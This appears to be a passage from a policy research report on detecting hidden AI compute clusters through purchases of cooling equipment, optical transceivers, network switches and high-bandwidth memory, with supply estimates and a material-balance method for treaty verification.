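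The builder could also avoid cooling towers by using air-cooled chillers. Epoch AI identified rows of them at OpenAI's Abilene site, where a single building draws about as much power as the reference cluster. So although 10 megawatts is enough to make towers economical, a site far above that size may not have any.

The cooling equipment at a hidden 1-megawatt site would attract little notice, because close to 180,000 buildings, or 3 percent of the nearly 6 million the survey covered, have central chillers. A hidden 0.1-megawatt site would have the same kind of equipment as around 2.5 million buildings.

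At the other extreme, the reference cluster produces 150 megawatts of heat. Trane lists air-cooled chillers of 300 to 850 tons, and removing that much heat would take 51 of the largest. No hospital needs that many, so the plausible customers are other data centers, some very large factories, and district cooling plants, which supply chilled water to whole neighborhoods. If the order were split among ten sites, each would need six chillers, which a big hospital or university could well buy.

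Data centers still account for a minority of chiller makers' sales. Barclays estimated that they make up about 10 percent of Trane's sales and a low double-digit share of Johnson Controls', according to Particle.news' *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Hot-Water Cooling Rattles Data-Center HVAC Stocks*. Those shares cover everything the companies sell, so data centers may buy a larger fraction of the biggest chillers. A Chinese project could also buy from domestic makers such as Gree and Midea, and those purchases would not appear in foreign manufacturers' order books.

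### Warm water and fewer chillers

Because Rubin racks can be cooled with 45°C water, a builder can replace most chillers with dry coolers, which are large radiators with fans. In NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the company's director of data center cooling expects data centers in some climates to need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year.

When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January 2026 that such data centers need no chillers, shares in chiller makers fell. Bloomberg's *Data-Center Cooling Stocks Sink After Nvidia CEO’s CES Talk* (2026) reported a 6.2 percent drop at Johnson Controls. In Fierce Network's *Supercomputers can stay chill with hot water says Nvidia*, Alex Cordovil of the research firm Dell'Oro was more skeptical, explaining that operators have preferred cooler water because it lets processors run faster, and that nobody wants a data center to shut down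 in a heat wave. Demand has held up so far. Trane Technologies' *特灵科技公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026) reports that orders rose 20 percent in a year, although most of them are unrelated to data centers.

Cordovil's reasons apply less to a secret project, which could buy only dry coolers if it were in a cool country. An inspector watching the chiller makers might then see no orders, since an executive at the cooling company Accelsius told Fierce Network that dry coolers will probably come from different suppliers. Dry coolers are also easy to explain, because power plants that run on gas engines cool them with rows of similar radiators. A site with its own engines could order the dry coolers for its computers together with the radiators for its engines.

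Dry coolers would also remove the trace left by water use. NVIDIA puts the water use of a conventional cooling-tower system at about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year. At 150 megawatts, that is 390 million gallons a year, or more than a million a day, which a water utility would notice. A closed loop with dry coolers uses almost no water after it is first filled.

### Older processors reverse the signal

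H100s commonly come in air-cooled servers that draw about 10 kilowatts each, so a rack with two of them stays within the limit for ordinary air cooling. At that density, 100,000 H100s would fill 6,250 racks. The builder would need a much larger hall than for 158 Rubin racks, but no cold plates, couplings, manifolds or coolant distribution units. It would instead buy indoor air handlers, which all kinds of data centers use and which have a lead time of only about 24 weeks in North America.

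Hidden processors are likely to be older, air-cooled ones, but some newer ones also use air cooling. I-Connect007 reports that the less dense versions of Nvidia's Blackwell servers do. The same article reported that Chinese cloud companies other than Alibaba were air-cooling their own AI chips, though Zhou finds that Chinese servers have since begun to use liquid cooling more often. If liquid cooling keeps spreading, the later an agreement starts, the more hidden chips will need it.

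But older processors make chillers harder to avoid, because 45°C air can't cool them. The H100 cluster would need up to 42,650 tons of refrigeration but no specialized parts, while the Rubin cluster would need about 30 specialized pumping units and perhaps no refrigeration. An inspector who monitored only chiller suppliers or only pumping-unit suppliers would miss one of these clusters. In a cold climate, the H100s might escape both kinds of monitoring, because fans can cool a hall directly with outdoor air for much of the year.

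### From order to operation

A 50-megawatt data center takes about 18 months to build, according to Connect CRE. Suppose the chillers must arrive five months before opening for installation and testing. If delivery takes 26 to 40 weeks, the builder would order them 11 to 14 months before opening, or four to seven months after construction began. Satellite images might already show the construction by then. Finding the order would do little to reveal the site sooner, but it could show that an unexplained building was going to produce a great deal of heat.

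Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction* warns that one missed delivery can delay commissioning by six months, which gives builders a reason to order earlier. It also describes witness testing, in which the customer's representatives watch the equipment run before accepting it. A secret project would have to send someone to the factory, or skip the test and risk getting a faulty machine.

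A chiller order is most useful as evidence when there is no visible construction. If a state puts its cluster in a factory or mine that already has a power supply, cooling may be its first large purchase. It could still avoid ordering chillers by using existing stock or renting. Connect CRE reports that some developers hold 6 to 12 months' worth of equipment. Aggreko and other rental companies can deliver mobile chillers within days to hospitals and factories whose own have failed, but a year-long rental would not look like an emergency replacement.

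## Network switches and optical transceivers

An order for hundreds of thousands of fast optical transceivers almost always comes from a cloud company or an AI developer, whereas a steelworks may also need a large transformer and a hospital may also need chillers. The reference cluster would need up to 600,000 transceivers, or about 1 percent of the fast transceivers forecast to ship in 2026. That is a larger share than its transformers or turbines would take of their markets. Transceiver orders have limits as an indicator, however, because builders install transceivers late, Chinese companies make most of them, and the owner of an existing cluster could move its network along with its processors.

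### Why training needs a second network

Nvidia connects the 72 processors in one of its racks through switches built into the rack. Each processor also has a network card that connects it to a second network that joins the racks, as *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) explains. H100 servers follow the same pattern with eight processors each. Training a large model depends on the second network because a single rack would take too long.

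In the most common method, data parallelism, groups of processors each hold a copy of the model and work on different batches of text. At each step, every group computes gradients, which are numbers showing how to adjust each parameter, and the groups average their gradients before starting the next step. Scher and Thiergart estimate the traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and which Meta trained largely on groups of 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, each group sends about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds and receives the same amount, which is 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

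Ordinary cloud traffic is mostly separate requests from many customers, so a delay affects only one of them. The servers rarely all transmit at once, so an operator can save money by giving the upper layers of the network less capacity than the servers could use if they did. In AI training, thousands of processors transmit at the same moment and then wait for the slowest. According to Semiconductor Today's *As AI models scale 100x every two years, Yole maps shift* (2026), slow connections leave expensive processors idle.

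### Counting switches and transceivers

Engineers usually build the second network as a fat tree, which consists of layers of switches. The tree is non-blocking if every processor can transmit at full speed at the same time, which requires each switch below the top layer to have as many ports leading up as leading down.

Suppose every switch has k ports. In a two-layer tree, each bottom switch connects k/2 ports to processors and k/2 to the top layer. A top switch can connect to k bottom switches, so the network serves k × k/2 = k²/2 processors. Together, the bottom switches have k²/2 upward links, which fill the ports of k/2 top switches. The total is k + k/2 = 3k/2 switches.

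In a three-layer tree, the builder groups switches into k pods, each with k/2 bottom switches and k/2 middle ones. Each pod serves k/2 × k/2 = k²/4 processors, so the k pods serve k³/4. The pods contain k² switches, and the top layer adds k²/4 more, for a total of 5k²/4. *Benchmarking Quantum Data Center Architectures* (2026) gives the same formula.

Two layers of 128-port switches can serve only 8,192 processors, so the reference cluster of 100,000 would need a third layer. Three full layers could serve 524,288 processors, so the builder can leave most of the network out. With k ports per switch, a three-layer network needs 5/k switches per processor and a two-layer network needs 3/k. The cluster would therefore need 100,000 × 5/128, or about 3,900 switches. With 512-port switches, two layers are enough, and the builder needs only 100,000 × 3/512, or about 590.

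A non-blocking tree has one link per processor at each level, with a transceiver at each end of the link. For 100,000 processors, two layers therefore require 200,000 links and 400,000 transceivers, and three layers require 300,000 links and 600,000 transceivers. *Automated Design of Two-Layer Fat-Tree Networks* (2013) counts three switch ports per processor in two layers and five in three. Adding the port on the processor's network card makes four and six, which matches these transceiver totals.

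Real networks differ from these formulas. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* cites a design for 8,192 processors that uses 292 switches instead of 192, because each switch in the bottom layer serves only 32 processors. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip supports 512 ports, but only at 200 gigabits per second each, half the speed of an H100's connection. Keeping the full speed would take two parallel networks and about 1,170 switches.

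Copper cables could replace many of the transceivers. They work at distances up to about three meters, so a builder who put every processor that close to its first switch could avoid 200,000 transceivers. This isn't always practical, because many AI clusters connect the eight processors in a server to eight different switches, some of which are too far away.

Giving the network's top layer less capacity also reduces the number of switches and transceivers. Meta trained Llama 3 on a network whose top layer had a seventh of the capacity of a non-blocking design. Each H100 in the Llama example sends about 6 gigabytes of gradients per step, which takes at least an eighth of a second over its 50-gigabyte-per-second connection. With a seventh of the capacity, the transfer would take about 0.9 seconds of a 6.2-second step, and some of it could overlap with computing. A secret project could probably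 accept the delay.

| Network for about 100,000 processors | Switches | Transceivers, all links optical | Transceivers, copper at the bottom level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers of 128-port switches | 3,900 | 600,000 | 400,000 |
| The same, with a top layer at one-seventh capacity | 2,570 | 429,000 | 229,000 |
| Two layers of 512-port switches | 590 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Twelve separate sites of 8,192, each with two layers of 128-port switches | 2,300 | 393,000 | 197,000 |

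Another reason the transceiver counts are upper limits is that an 800-gigabit module can carry two of the H100's 400-gigabit connections. If the builder used these modules on the switches, the largest network would need 250,000 of them, plus 100,000 slower modules at the servers.

Splitting the cluster among many sites, as in the last row of the table, requires more transformers and generators but fewer switches and transceivers, because small sites don't need the third layer of switches.

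### One percent of a fast-growing market

DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave* reports TrendForce's forecast that shipments of transceivers running at 800 gigabits per second or more would grow from 24 million in 2025 to nearly 63 million in 2026. The largest network in the table would use 0.95 percent of the 2026 total, and the two-layer network with copper at the bottom about 0.3 percent.

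TrendForce's estimate of market value in *Global AI Optical Transceiver Market to Reach US$26 Billion in 2026* (2026) implies an average price of roughly $400 per transceiver. At that price, the full 600,000 would cost about $250 million, compared with around $3 billion for the processors.

An analyst could not find an order of this size in industry totals. Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025* (2026) counts just over 42 million transceivers of 400 gigabits or more shipped in 2025. For the same year and speeds, Martin Vallo of the research firm Yole Group gives more than 55 million in *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints*. The two figures differ by about 13 million transceivers, enough for more than 20 reference clusters.

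The cluster's share of transceiver demand will shrink as the market grows. 卜 reports in *高盛大幅上修27/28年光模块需求，称供应链紧张将是明年最大出货瓶颈* that Goldman Sachs, after visiting 15 Chinese optics companies, raised its forecast of demand for transceivers of 800 gigabits and above to 144 million units in 2027 and 171 million in 2028. The reference cluster's largest order would be 0.4 percent of the 2027 figure.

Comparing deliveries with the needs of declared sites would be more promising here than for transformers, because nearly everyone who buys equipment this fast runs data centers. But an AI chip can need two to six transceivers, depending on the network. An error of one transceiver per chip, across the world's roughly 20 million AI chips, would equal the orders of 33 reference clusters. Inspectors would therefore have to count the links at each declared site and allow for spares and for cloud data centers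 that do no AI work.

### Makers and shortages

Broadcom and Nvidia make most of the chips inside fast data-center switches, followed by Marvell and Cisco. Arista, Cisco and Nvidia sell finished switches, and contract manufacturers such as Celestica and Accton build many of the switches that cloud companies design for themselves. Nvidia is almost the only maker of switches for InfiniBand, a networking standard found mainly in supercomputers and AI clusters, so its sales records would show who had bought thousands of these switches. A secret project would therefore do better with Ethernet, which ordinary data centers use and xAI chose for Colossus.

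Cignal AI ranks Innolight first in 2025 transceiver revenue, followed by Eoptolink and Coherent. A different group of companies supplies their components, which include lasers and usually a digital signal processor, a chip that cleans up the electrical signal. Marvell and Broadcom are the main makers of these processors. Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers* (2026) forecasts that Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric will hold 55 percent of the market for the two main types of laser.

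Lasers are the tightest constraint. Vallo reports that large customers have reserved much of the capacity for one type of laser, which has lengthened waiting times and pushed other buyers toward different designs. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained* puts demand for fast data-center optics about 30 percent above supply. In November 2026, Lumentum described its capacity as effectively sold out, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026). Marvell has since agreed to buy Lumentum for $115 billion, and the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2028, according to Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* (2026). The combined company's records would then cover a large part of the supply of both lasers and signal processors.

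Those books would not identify a hidden cluster, because the companies sell to module makers, not data-center builders. The cluster's share would also be too small to notice. A typical 800-gigabit module has eight channels, so 600,000 modules would use 4.8 million lasers even if each channel had its own. Factories worldwide can make 50.7 million a month, so the order would take about three days of their output.

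Makers don't publish an average wait for transceivers, and the wait probably depends heavily on the buyer. Nvidia, Google and Meta reserve laser capacity in advance. A front company with no purchasing history would presumably wait months longer or pay a broker, so it might order early. But builders don't plug in transceivers until the racks are in place, so a project with good supplier contacts could order them well after its transformers.

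A transceiver order probably means a real cluster. The companies that Goldman Sachs visited insisted that every module they ship goes into a data center and that customers aren't stockpiling. They have an interest in saying so, since investors worry about inflated orders. But faster transceivers replace each generation after only one or two years, which makes stockpiling them riskier than stockpiling transformers.

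The short product cycle could also expose a project that uses old processors. H100s need 400-gigabit connections, and most new AI clusters have moved to faster ones. HKEXnews' *Industry Overview*, from a Chinese transceiver maker's draft prospectus, includes a forecast by the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that sales of 400-gigabit modules will fall from 47.6 billion yuan in 2025 to 16.1 billion in 2030. A large order would be easier to notice in that smaller market. But cloud companies replacing their networks will have millions of used modules to sell, and a builder could run the old connections through newer 800-gigabit modules.

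An owner who moves H100s out of an old data center might not have to buy new switches or transceivers, because technicians can unplug the existing ones and move them with the servers. The new building would still need power and cooling. An inspector looking for the missing H100s should therefore expect to see electrical orders before network orders, and perhaps no network orders at all.

Some purchases would continue after the site opened. Meta's Llama 3 training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* lists unstable transceivers among the most common problems in such clusters. Technicians usually unplug and reinsert the module or clean the fiber, but some modules fail permanently. If 2 percent of the site's 600,000 transceivers failed each year, it would need 12,000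 replacements, an order small enough for the buyer to spread easily among several distributors.

### How much of the industry is Chinese

Most transceivers come from Chinese companies, though the share depends on what analysts count. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (Kwon, 2026) cites Counterpoint Research as saying that Chinese companies accounted for about two-thirds of worldwide shipments in 2025 and about 60 percent of revenue from data-center modules. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share of the global market at 56 percent.

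Chinese suppliers' share is higher for the fastest modules. In Frost & Sullivan's ranking, eight Chinese suppliers together had about 73 percent of 2025 revenue from modules of 800 gigabits and above. The total Chinese share may be higher, since some of the smaller companies outside the ranking are probably Chinese too. The top two suppliers had 60 percent between them. The ranking conceals most companies' names, but the descriptions and revenue of these two fit Innolight and Eoptolink.

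Few companies make the fastest transceivers, so an inspector could learn a lot from two or three order books, far more than from the same number of transformer makers' books. But Beijing has the easiest access to the transceiver makers' books. It could look for an American project among Innolight's customers, while Washington would have no comparable way to find a Chinese project that bought from the same company. However, the large makers also have factories outside China, partly because foreign customers ask for them, and the governments that host those factories could see what they ship.

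An American project could avoid Chinese suppliers by buying from Coherent, but it would be a conspicuous customer. Frost & Sullivan's figures for a company that matches Coherent's description show revenue of 5.1 billion yuan from the fastest modules in 2025. At $400 each, 600,000 transceivers would cost about a third of that revenue. Coherent has been growing, so the fraction would be smaller now.

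In August 2026, Martindale reported that the US Federal Communications Commission had proposed banning imports of Chinese transceivers. The final rule in September left them out (Kwon; Lee and Cheng, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). Kwon explains that American data-center builders could not replace Chinese suppliers quickly. If a later ban took effect, Beijing would lose much of its information about American purchases.

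The US government has some influence over China's supply, because Chinese module makers still import many of their best lasers and signal processors. American component makers could report unusual growth in a Chinese customer's purchases, but the market is growing so fast that almost every customer's purchases look unusual. This influence may also fade, because one Chinese company, Dongshan Precision, already mass-produces lasers for 200-gigabit channels. A shortage of signal processors limits its output, but it has secured 10 million of them for 2027.

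Customs officers would find transceivers harder to track than heavy equipment. At about 100 grams each, 600,000 modules weigh 60 tons, which a single large cargo aircraft could carry. Active optical cables, which have transceivers permanently attached at both ends, could enter the country declared as cable.

### Do these purchases indicate training?

An agreement might allow companies to run finished models but restrict the training of new ones. Judging by Scher and Thiergart's numbers, the two activities need very different networks. A group of 128 H100s training Llama exchanges 131 gigabytes per second with other groups. The same group answering users' questions would need about 85 kilobytes per second, 1.5 million times less, because it takes in and sends out only text.

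That comparison applies to traffic between groups, but most of a network's switches and transceivers are closer to the processors. Inference on a very large model also needs fast links among the processors that share it. DeepSeek, for instance, designed a system that used 320 processors together to run its V3 model. Two layers of 128-port switches can easily connect a group of that size.

Only the top layer of switches therefore distinguishes a large training cluster from many inference groups in the same building. In a network like Meta's, where the top layer runs at one-seventh capacity, it would contain about 110 switches, and the links to it would use 29,000 transceivers. Nearly all the other network purchases could be the same for either purpose. An inspector would need to know how the builder meant to connect the switches, which a sales record doesn't show.

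A commercial operator also has good reason to buy the full network for a site that mostly runs models, because demand for inference varies and the same processors can do training when demand is low. Buying the top layer of the network suggests that the owner wants to be able to train a large model, but does not show that it has done so.

The lack of a top layer doesn't rule out training either. Scher and Thiergart discuss methods that let groups work separately for many steps before exchanging results. A 150-million-parameter model performed about as well as normal when its groups exchanged results only once every 500 steps. A 1.1-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than normal with 125 steps between exchanges. A different method compressed gradients by a factor of 117 without harming the fine-tuning of a finished model.

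Assuming each approach cuts traffic a hundredfold, they estimate that training could need 10,000 times less traffic, or about 13 megabytes per second for each group in the Llama example. They call the estimate rough. The models in the first two experiments were hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Llama, and the savings may not multiply. But even a fraction of that reduction would let a builder replace the top layer with a few ordinary connections.

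Training methods have also changed. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer might use most of its computing to generate examples for a model to learn from, which is inference. Groups of chips doing this work hardly need to communicate with one another, so a project that used its hidden cluster mainly this way could buy the same kind of network as an inference site.

Purchase records might be more useful at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connection between groups of 128 processors to about 1 megabit per second at sites that are supposed to do only inference. Loading Llama at that speed would take 75 days, so operators would need occasional access to faster links, perhaps once every 48 hours. A site under such a limit would have no obvious need for hundreds of top-layer switches, so an order for them would justify an inspection.

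### Designs that change what a builder buys

A cluster built with newer processors needs fewer transceivers. The reference cluster would need only 11,300 Rubins, and Nvidia connects the 72 in each rack with copper instead of optics. At four transceivers per processor, a two-layer network between the racks would need about 45,000. These would have to be faster than the transceivers used with H100s, or several would have to work in parallel for each processor, but the order would still be much smaller than the 400,000 for H100s.

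Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 increases the number of transceivers needed because it uses optical links where Nvidia uses copper. It joins 384 Ascend 910C processors in 16 racks. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 6,912 transceivers in each system, or 18 per processor. A 910C is about 0.8 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit calculations, so matching the reference cluster would take about 127,000 of them. They would fill 330 systems and use 2.3 million transceivers, nearly four times as many as the largest H100 network.

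The companies that Goldman Sachs visited expect Chinese demand to exceed 50 million modules, so this order would be close to 5 percent of that demand. That is a larger share of a national market than any other hidden-cluster purchase considered so far. But the sellers would probably all be Chinese, and Huawei could combine the order with those for its declared customers.

Co-packaged optics move the conversion from electricity to light into the switch, beside its main chip. A two-layer network built this way would need no separate transceivers on its switches. If copper also connected the processors to the bottom layer, the builder would not have to order any transceivers. The builder would instead need about 590 switches with co-packaged optics. Nvidia and Broadcom lead the development of these switches.

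Goldman Sachs expects manufacturers to ship 10,000 of these switches in 2026 and 92,000 in 2027. The cluster's order would be 6 percent of shipments in 2026 and 0.6 percent in 2027. For now, an inspector could plausibly track every buyer. That may not last, since Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026) forecasts tens of millions of co-packaged ports a year by 2030. Vallo expects co-packaged optics to have little effect on sales of ordinary transceivers over the next three years, so a secret project could easily keep using ordinary ones.

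An optical circuit switch uses tiny mirrors or similar parts to direct light from one fiber to another without converting it to electricity. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* notes that changing a connection can take seconds, including the time the transceivers need to restart. That is too slow for routing individual messages, but these switches can replace the top layer of a fat tree when traffic follows a predictable pattern. In the largest network, this would remove about 780 ordinary switches and 100,000 transceivers.

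Google is the main user of optical circuit switches, which it uses in clusters of its own AI processors. Cignal AI expects sales outside Google's internal deployments to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and according to its *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*, Google has begun buying from other companies. Because there are so few buyers, an unexplained order would attract attention. But clusters can work without these switches, so a builder careful to avoid detection would leave them out.

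Companies have also started to connect separate data centers into one cluster. DIGITIMES's *AI基礎建設邁向Scale Across 相干光供應鏈需求快速升溫* (2026) describes cloud companies spreading processors among buildings 2 to 40 kilometers apart because a single site doesn't have enough power, space or cooling. At these distances and speeds, companies use coherent transceivers, which cost more than ordinary ones and encode data in more properties of the light wave. According to Cignal AI, Meta is the first to deploy the latest 800-gigabit type on a large scale. Cignal AI expects sales of equipment for multi-site training to reach $9.1 billion by 2030.

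A cluster split among ten sites would need very few coherent transceivers, so purchases of them would be a weak sign of one. Each site could average its own gradients and send only the result, which in the Llama example requires about 1,050 gigabits per second (131 gigabytes) in each direction. Two 800-gigabit links per site could carry this if the exchange continued while the processors worked on the next step. Connecting all ten sites to a central point would then take 40 coherent transceivers. A model ten times as large would need about 280, which a telephone company might buy for one upgrade. With the savings that Scher and Thiergart consider possible, each site could manage with about 105 megabits per second, which an ordinary business internet connection can provide.

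## High-bandwidth memory

Purchases of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can show roughly how many AI processors a country can make, but not where they are installed, because data-center builders buy processors with the memory already inside. A state hiding processors it already owns doesn't need to buy any HBM. HBM records could mainly help detect secret production of new chips, and they would be more useful for monitoring China than the United States because Chinese companies have so little HBM.

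### From memory chip to finished processor

HBM is made of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. The maker thins the DRAM chips, runs copper connections vertically through them, and stacks them. It ships the finished stacks to a packaging plant, usually one owned by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The plant mounts the stacks beside the processor on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI assumes this happens about eight weeks before the finished processor ships, so a delivery of HBM gives only a few months' warning of a new cluster.

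If packaging fails, the plant normally scraps the memory along with the processor. Epoch AI puts the success rate, or packaging yield, at 95 to 99 percent for TSMC's more mature process.

Few companies buy HBM for anything other than AI. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used about 90 percent of the $35 billion worth sold in 2025, and Nvidia alone used 69 percent.

### Stacks for 100,000 H100-equivalents

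An H100 has five active stacks of 16 gigabytes each, so 100,000 of them need 500,000 stacks. Packaging failures would raise this to between 505,000 and 526,000. Nvidia's Blackwell processors have eight stacks each, according to Epoch AI, and so do its newer Rubins. But a Rubin does so much more computing that a cluster with the same total computing power needs far fewer stacks.

Huawei's processors need more memory for the same amount of computing. The Ascend 910C has eight stacks of memory. The newer 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory and about half the 8-bit performance of an H100. The table assumes that each of the 950DT's stacks holds 24 gigabytes, a common size.

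| Processor | Number needed | Stacks in each | Total stacks | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 100,000 | 5 | 500,000 | 8.0 million GB |
| Nvidia Rubin | 11,300 | 8 | 90,400 | 3.3 million GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 127,000 | 8 | 1,016,000 | 16.3 million GB |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 200,000 | 6 | 1,200,000 | 28.8 million GB |

The H100s' memory would cost $96 million to $120 million at $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the price Epoch AI uses for an older generation of HBM. That is about 0.3 percent of the 2025 market, and a large chip designer could add that much memory to a regular order without attracting attention.

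A Chinese project would stand out much more. Epoch AI estimates that China's two HBM producers, CXMT and XMC, can supply enough HBM in 2026 for about 240,000 units of a smaller, 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. A cluster of 200,000 would use five-sixths of that supply.

### Three makers, all sold out

SK Hynix had 50 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 percent and Micron 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung 15 percent. Counterpoint expects Samsung to take the lead in 2027 because customers have responded well to its newest generation, HBM4, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Because there are only three large producers, Koopmanschap and Barten consider it feasible to monitor production, or even to halt it as a last resort.

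Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three makers as effectively sold out. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, and Counterpoint doesn't expect the main new memory factories to start production until 2028. A front company with no purchasing history would therefore struggle to buy half a million stacks directly from a maker.

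Forecasters have disagreed about HBM prices. In August, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast a slight dip in the average price in 2026 before a sharp rise in 2027. But in November, 第一财经's *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录* (2026) cited Counterpoint as saying that prices were still rising as new generations came out. TrendForce's latest forecast is that contract prices for ordinary DRAM will rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, or 15 to 20 percent with HBM included, according to 박's *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (2026). An analyst who estimates HBM supply from the makers' revenue has to correct for price changes to avoid mistaking a price rise for extra memory.

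### CXMT's slow start

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, had 10 percent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter but has only begun to make HBM. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that it was producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation that still accounts for most HBM revenue. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cites two people familiar with the plans, who said only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output was usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. One of them expected limited production to begin by the end of December. In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

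*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Inspectors might also have to visit more plants in China than elsewhere. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron stack their own memory, while Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are preparing to stack it for CXMT.

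### The rush before the export controls

On December 2, 2024, the US Commerce Department announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the four weeks between those dates. They put Samsung's total direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks, and the total from all sources at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. They describe the rule as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E. But much of what Samsung rushed out was probably HBM2E, which suggests that Samsung and its customers expected the rule to cover HBM2E too.

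Epoch AI used a different method and found signs of the same stockpiling. It estimated the world's HBM supply by dividing each maker's HBM revenue by its market share, then subtracted the memory in chips made for the four big American designers. In the last quarter of 2024, this left 36 percent of supply, or about $2.65 billion, unexplained. The unexplained share fell to 15 percent in the next quarter, after the controls took effect.

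Samsung's December shipments would have been worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, assuming 16-gigabyte stacks, so they could account for half to two-thirds of the unexplained memory. The rest may have gone to other Chinese buyers or to designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, such as Meta and Microsoft, and some of it may be estimation error. Still, Epoch AI calculated the unexplained amount without using Samsung's shipment figures, so the two findings support each other.

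Patel and colleagues blame the rush partly on months of press coverage before the announcement. An AI agreement would probably take longer to negotiate than an export rule, and a state that expected to be bound by it could stockpile HBM in the meantime.

Later changes to the US rules have mainly concerned finished processors, which already contain their memory. In April 2025, the United States began requiring licenses for the H20, a processor Nvidia designed for China. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. A more recent policy allows licensed exports of the H200 if they won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests using its figures to check that condition, so export officials may already need the kind of accounting that an AI agreement would require.

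Nvidia reportedly had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably meant for China. At 141 gigabytes each, they contain about 99 million gigabytes of HBM. That is nearly half the capacity of China's 13 million stacks, if those hold 16 gigabytes each.

### Memory inside other packages

After the controls took effect, some HBM reached China attached to chips that didn't work. Patel and colleagues found that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied these packages, apparently so that the buyer could remove the memory. The researchers believe the trade stopped after they exposed it, because the companies' revenue returned to normal, but they warn that other routes may exist. Sources told Reuters that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, sometimes at several times the normal price.

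Much more HBM has probably entered China inside smuggled processors. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents that left legitimate supply chains according to indictments and news reports, then adjusts for unproven allegations and undetected cases. Epoch AI guessed that investigators and journalists had detected about 25 percent of the total, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The second calculation multiplies the number of sellers in China by the quantity each probably sold.

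Epoch AI's median estimate is about 466,000 physical chips. Most of them carry five to eight HBM stacks, so together they would contain roughly 2.3 million to 3.7 million stacks. An inspector who checked only the trade in HBM not yet attached to chips would miss all of this memory.

One case shows how comparing purchases with installations can reveal missing chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may or may not have gone to China.

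### Comparing memory with declared processors

A material balance applies the same idea to a whole country. Inspectors would add up the HBM that the country had made or bought, calculate how many processors it could have produced, and compare this with the number it declared:

Expected processors = (old stock + new supply − remaining stock) × packaging yield ÷ memory per processor

Gap = expected processors − declared processors

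Published estimates are enough to try this for China. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei produced 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs with four stacks each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If all the others were 910Bs, the finished processors contained about 7.9 million stacks. China had obtained 13 million stacks, so up to 5 million were left.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 430,000 new 910Cs in 2026 from old and smuggled memory. If China declared that many, the size of the gap would depend on how many packages had failed during production.

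| Assumed packaging yield | 910Cs that the leftover memory could make | Gap | Gap in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 610,000 | 180,000 | 142,000 |
| 90% | 480,000 | 50,000 | 39,000 |
| 87% | 430,000 | 0 | 0 |

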